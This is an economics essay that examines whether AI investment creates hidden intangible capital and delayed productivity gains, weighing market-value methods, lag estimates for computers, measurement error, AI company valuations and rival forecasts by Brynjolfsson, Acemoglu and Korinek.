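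### Hype, monopoly and reverse causation

Baruch Lev, an accounting professor at New York University, warned at the 2002 conference where Hall and colleagues spoke that people "are confused between intangibles and hype or fraud." Commentators had described Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as rich in intangibles that then vanished. Lev read its annual reports and found no significant R&D, no mention of training costs and only 20 patents. Enron had spent $700 million to $800 million on trading software over several years, compared with about $8 billion on physical assets in its last three years. Its market value reached $70 billion in 2000, and anyone who subtracted book value from that and called the difference intangible capital would have counted assets Enron did not have.

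The same confusion is possible with AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines Chinese companies that exaggerate how much AI work they do, a practice called "AI washing." The shares of the worst exaggerators earned unusually high returns in the three to six months after their claims. In that period, a market-value regression based on companies' own descriptions of their AI work would make AI appear to create value.

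Hall pointed out that in 1980, the capital implied by share and bond prices was about half of what companies had accumulated through recorded investment. Taken literally, this meant that companies owned a negative quantity of intangibles. Hall still thought the stock market was rational and that companies had built a great deal of intangible capital in the 1990s, but advised caution about any explanation that worked only when prices were high.

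Brynjolfsson and Hitt's approach avoids part of this problem. They asked whether firms with more computers were worth more than other firms with similar assets, rather than treating the whole gap between market and book value as intangible capital. General enthusiasm for shares would not by itself create that difference. Enthusiasm for technology shares could create it, but their data ended in 1997, before the worst of the dot-com boom. They also noted that the intangibles they had estimated "predicted" the later surge in productivity. In the work with LinkedIn data, the link between IT and market value was still there long after the crash. Estimates for generative AI have no comparable record.

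Monopoly profits are harder to rule out. Hall's method assumes competitive markets, so if an AI system helps a firm lock in its customers and raise prices, the extra profit counts as digital capital. This problem is more serious because the estimated capital is so concentrated in the most valuable firms. A firm can also be worth more than it cost to build without having a monopoly. Hall doubted that there was enough hidden investment in the 1990s to explain market values, and suggested that companies such as Dell had made capital gains on good ideas. In that case too, market value would overstate what the firm had invested.

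Success might also lead firms to invest in technology, since valuable firms can afford more computers and engineers. When Tambe and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between firms, the estimate of $14 per dollar of IT labor fell to about $9. As with the earlier productivity estimates, slow-changing intangibles could explain part of that drop. Brynjolfsson and Hitt had also found that a dollar of computers added only about a dollar of market value when they compared changes over a single year, but the larger figure returned when they compared changes over more than three years. That counts against firms buying computers whenever their share price jumps, but it doesn't rule out successful firms gradually gaining more market value and more technology than others.

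### Companies that sell AI

The 2002 study excluded producers of computers and software, so its result applies to firms that use computers, such as retailers and manufacturers. In those firms, computers are a sign of training and reorganization. A company that sells AI models is valuable mainly because of what investors expect customers to pay for them. The $12 estimate therefore doesn't justify treating that company's market value as a measure of productive capital.

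Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, shows how much AI company valuations depend on assumptions about the distant future. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when its annualized revenue was about $24 billion. To justify that price with a 15% discount rate and cash margins that rise to 25%, OpenAI would need annual revenue of $1.32 trillion in ten years. With a 10% discount rate, it would need $571 billion. At the 15% rate, about three-quarters of the value comes from cash the company would generate after the tenth year. A change in the return investors demand can therefore change the valuation greatly, even if the company's technology stays the same.

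Peterson also points out that AI developers may not capture the gains from their own products. Competition could push down the price of AI models while the companies that use them develop valuable new ways of working. AI suppliers would then be worth less even as the intangible capital that Hitt studied grew.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns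 on AI spending and possible delays to data center construction.

These are worries about future profits, and none of them implies that companies suddenly became worse at using AI. In the earlier example, a firm had 112 units of digital capital at a price of 1.35. If its market value then drops by a quarter, the price in Hall's equations falls to 1.01 while the quantity stays at about 112. The equations can't show whether the earlier premium was a reasonable payment for capital that is hard to install or a mistake that investors have now corrected.

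The dot-com crash halved the estimated value of digital capital, but most of the quantity survived, and firms later added to it. Similarly, neither the boom in AI shares nor a crash would prove whether the capital behind them is real.

The fall in chip stocks mostly concerns companies that supply AI rather than those that use it. A better test would compare AI users of similar size and industry that differ in how many AI staff they employ and how far they have reorganized their work. If the heavy users lose their stock-market premium while keeping the same staff and processes, most of it reflected how investors priced the shares rather than real capital. If the premium lasts for several years, real capital becomes a more likely explanation, although market power could also be the cause.

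To tell those two apart, researchers would need a measure of quantity that doesn't come from share prices, such as a survey of spending on training and redesign. Lev complained that companies published almost no such data and that managers knew little more than investors did. Researchers would then have to check whether companies with more of this capital produce more from the same recorded inputs. They would need to measure physical output or adjust for each company's own prices, because a company with market power can increase its revenue by charging more for the same product.

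## How long the gains take, and what that means for forecasts

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times greater. This is Hitt's main evidence that the gains from a technology lag the spending on it.

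### Comparing changes over longer periods

A long difference compares changes over several years instead of one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) set out the method in an earlier draft that covered about 600 firms. They calculated how much each firm's productivity grew after accounting for labor and ordinary capital, then estimated how that growth varied with growth in the firm's computers, using changes over one year, two years, and so on up to seven. Each estimate is an elasticity, the percentage rise in output that goes with a 1% rise in computers. Computers cost these firms about 1% of their value added, so an elasticity of 0.01 means a normal return and 0.03 means three times that.

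The table shows their estimates for computers, along with later ones by Tambe, Hitt and colleagues for digital capital.

| Years compared | Computers, basic estimate | Computers, corrected for survey errors | Digital capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
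| 7 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.026 |

The basic estimates for computers generally rise as the comparison period lengthens, but they drop almost to zero at three years, and the seven-year figure has a wide margin of error. A seven-year change includes computers bought in both the first and last years, so the estimates don't mean that a firm waits seven years for a return. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated the annual return directly, it peaked at 114% in the four-year comparisons, against an annual cost of 42%, and then fell to around 90% in longer comparisons.

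A rival explanation involves no delay at all. The computer data came from surveys, which contain mistakes. A firm's computers may change little in a year, so mistakes can make up much of the recorded change. Over seven years the real change is larger, while the mistakes are about the same size. Random mistakes pull the estimate toward zero by an amount that depends on this balance:

```
estimate = true effect × real variance / (real variance + error variance)
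```

Suppose the true effect is 0.03 and is immediate. If real one-year changes have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors have a variance of 2, the estimate is a third of 0.03, or 0.01. If the real variance grows to 7 over seven years and the error variance stays at 2, the estimate is seven-ninths of 0.03, or about 0.023. These invented numbers come close to the pattern in the table, even though the computers in the example have their full effect immediately. Tambe and colleagues cite the 2003 paper for an estimate that errors may account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the computer data, so it is a serious possibility that measurement error produced the pattern.

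Brynjolfsson and Hitt gave two answers. First, they repeated the analysis using only the part of computer growth that they could predict from other information, such as interest rates and the share of a firm's PCs on a local network, because survey mistakes shouldn't affect that part. They reported that the upward trend remained, but the corrected estimates rise for three years, fall for two and then rise again. They also conceded that their predictors were "less than ideal." Second, they argued that if mistakes do explain the pattern, the true effect is at least as large as the long-run estimate. With this answer they defend the size of computers' contribution but give up the delay, which is the finding that people forecasting AI's effects want to use.

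A comparison with research and development (R&D) offers better support for a delay. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt added R&D to the analysis, the effect of computers still tended to rise over longer periods, but the effect of R&D did not. Reported R&D contains errors too. Lev, in the remarks by Hall and colleagues, called it "seriously noisy" because companies count equipment maintenance and quality control as R&D. If errors alone produced the upward trend for computers, R&D should probably have shown one as well.

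Brynjolfsson and Hitt also allowed for computers and technical staff that the surveys had missed. On their assumptions, each dollar of annual computer cost then returned about $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run. Software and other technical items could explain the rest only if firms had about $6.50 of them for every dollar of measured computers, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought implausible. They concluded that slow organizational change was the most likely reason for the rising returns.

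### The lag for digital capital

Tambe and colleagues used their estimates of digital capital, derived from share prices, to test how long productivity gains take to appear. When they compared changes over one year, the coefficient on digital capital was 0.005, and it rose to 0.026 for changes over ten years. They also compared each firm's productivity with its digital capital in the same year and in each of the three years before. In the abstract, they write that digital capital best predicts productivity about three years later, but in the text they put the peak at about two years, with a coefficient of 0.024. In the printed table, however, the coefficient is highest with no delay, at 0.019, and falls to 0.013 after one year and 0.010 after two or three.

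The long differences are therefore the stronger evidence, although errors in the digital capital estimates could also produce their upward slope. Another difficulty is that investors try to buy firms that will become more productive, so a measure based on share prices may predict productivity because investors guessed well, even if the capital was already having its full effect.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the gains from AI take two or three years to appear, firms that reorganized around ChatGPT in 2023 should have shown them by 2026. If they take five to seven years, those firms may not show them until 2028 to 2030. Hitt's evidence doesn't settle which range is right even for computers.

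Hitt's data don't show an initial loss. Computers earned a normal return over one year, and digital capital had a small positive effect. The early dip in measured productivity comes from the J-curve model.

### Delay, small gains or rapid change

Brynjolfsson expects large gains from AI after a delay, and thinks they have begun. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase." Revised figures had just lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. He calculated that productivity had risen about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. He has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson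 sees AI boosting US productivity*.

History gives some support to this view. Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of a general purpose technology, and that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb such technologies. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, provides the closest match to a J-curve in company data. It uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Businesses that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and older businesses lost the most. Earlier adopters that survived grew faster over time. The study covers industrial uses of AI before ChatGPT.

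Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, expects much less. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lays out the calculation that Acemoglu published in 2024, which multiplies four numbers:

```
20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%
```

In Acemoglu's calculation, tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of GDP. AI would cut labor costs on that work by an average of 27%. Labor accounts for 53.5% of the value of the work, so the total saving is about 14%. Saving 14% on 4.6% of the economy would raise TFP by 0.66% over the decade. The Stone Center's page, updated in November 2026, still lists these inputs.

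Acemoglu's argument is compatible with AI doing its tasks well. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes his reasoning that as AI takes over easy tasks, workers move to hard ones in fields such as healthcare and the skilled trades, where AI helps little. Those fields then make up more of the economy, so total productivity barely moves.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for three scenarios that run to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, published it.

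| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Portion of those tasks where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

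Korinek and colleagues give the fall in cost in logarithms. The table converts it to ordinary percentages, so multiplying the columns gives a result that is somewhat too low. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, GDP is 32% larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment is nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The scenarios are illustrations, and the economists don't claim that the extreme one will happen.

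Korinek responds to Acemoglu that tasks range gradually from easy to hard, so AI can do more of them as it improves. The delay may also be shorter than it was for computers, because AI agents can help with the reorganization that a computer in 1990 left to people. They can clean a firm's data, write the software that connects its systems and draft new procedures. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, expects bottlenecks to slow the gains in national data, but also points to coding agents that speed up work people had done by hand only weeks earlier.

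The formula can't show whether agents will shorten the delay, because it takes the portion of tasks where firms use AI as an input. The extreme scenario describes what rapid adoption would do to the economy, but not whether companies can reorganize that fast. Korinek says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

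### Are early losses investments?

A factory that loses output while its staff learn a new system looks the same in that year's accounts as one that bought a system it didn't need. The results for manufacturers can't fully separate the two, because businesses that adopted AI, lost money and closed drop out of the later figures, which may explain some of the apparent recovery.

Evidence that firms are making complementary investments would help, but there is little so far. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. In a version published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they add that most adopters rent intangible capital from AI providers. Firms that rent AI and change little else have few hidden assets to profit from later, though some may be using staff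 time to redesign work, which executives don't think of as capital.

In the same survey, executives reported that AI's benefits came mainly from innovation and higher demand. Acemoglu's formula would leave out much of this because it is based on the cost of existing tasks. The executives also believed that their productivity had risen by more than the measured figures showed, which could mean that the figures omit some output or that the executives are too optimistic.

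### Does reorganization still set the pace?

Large gains on single tasks have not yet become large gains for the economy. In *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level'*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raised productivity in their main model of American industries, but the result was less robust when they changed the assumed timing.

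Slow reorganization could explain the gap, but so could low use of AI. If AI makes 4% of the economy's work 30% more productive, the total gain is only about 1.2%, which would be hard to see when spread over several years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

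Agents can shorten a reorganization only by speeding up the work they can do. If a four-year project spends two years on data and software and two on retraining staff and agreeing on who decides what, agents that do the technical work ten times faster would still leave a project of 2.2 years. At MacroMed, the manufacturer whose workers ran new machines by old rules, the obstacle was habit, and faster software wouldn't have removed it. Agents would shorten the delay much more if firms handed whole processes to them and had fewer people to retrain. The best test would be to compare how long similar projects take at firms that use agents for the technical work and at firms that don't.

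The best recent evidence for rapid change is the record of AI forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, they passed $100 billion in July.

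These misses are a reason to distrust the low inputs in Acemoglu's 2024 calculation, which predates these models. They are weaker evidence about how fast firms reorganize, because a forecaster could have been far too cautious about what AI can do and still be right about how slowly companies change. The revenue shows that customers are spending a lot on AI, but $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad.

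### A prediction that could fail

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is well above the 1.4% average that Brynjolfsson used for comparison, but at the low end of the range for the past two years. Growth has not accelerated since Brynjolfsson said the harvest had begun. It was 2.7% in 2025, the same figure that Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives for 2024. Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, so a data center boom could raise it without any improvement in TFP.

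A fall in productivity growth wouldn't confirm a J-curve either. Hidden investment lowers measured growth, but so do failed projects and ordinary downturns. If weak growth is treated as a sign of investment and strong growth as the payoff, no productivity figure can contradict the theory. Hall saw a similar problem with intangibles in 2002, saying it was easy to tell a coherent story in which the big payoff lay in the future, but that tracking the actual returns was "the biggest mystery."

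In a $400 wager with the economist Robert Gordon, Brynjolfsson bet that productivity growth would average 1.8% a year in the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The result will be a poor test of the J-curve, because if the Federal Reserve economists are right about the recent pickup, he could win for reasons unrelated to AI. Acemoglu's forecast is also hard to test, because a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year is too small to detect in national data. Only much larger gains would count against it.

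A better test would follow firms that reorganized around AI in 2024, including those that later gave up or closed, and compare them with similar firms that did not. Researchers would need to record spending on training and redesign as it happened, so that nobody could relabel a failed project as an investment afterward. The longest lag in Hitt's computer results was seven years, so the test should run until the end of 2031. If the reorganized firms are still no more productive than the comparison group by then, after researchers account for the extra capital invested, the J-curve's prediction will have failed for that generation of AI projects.
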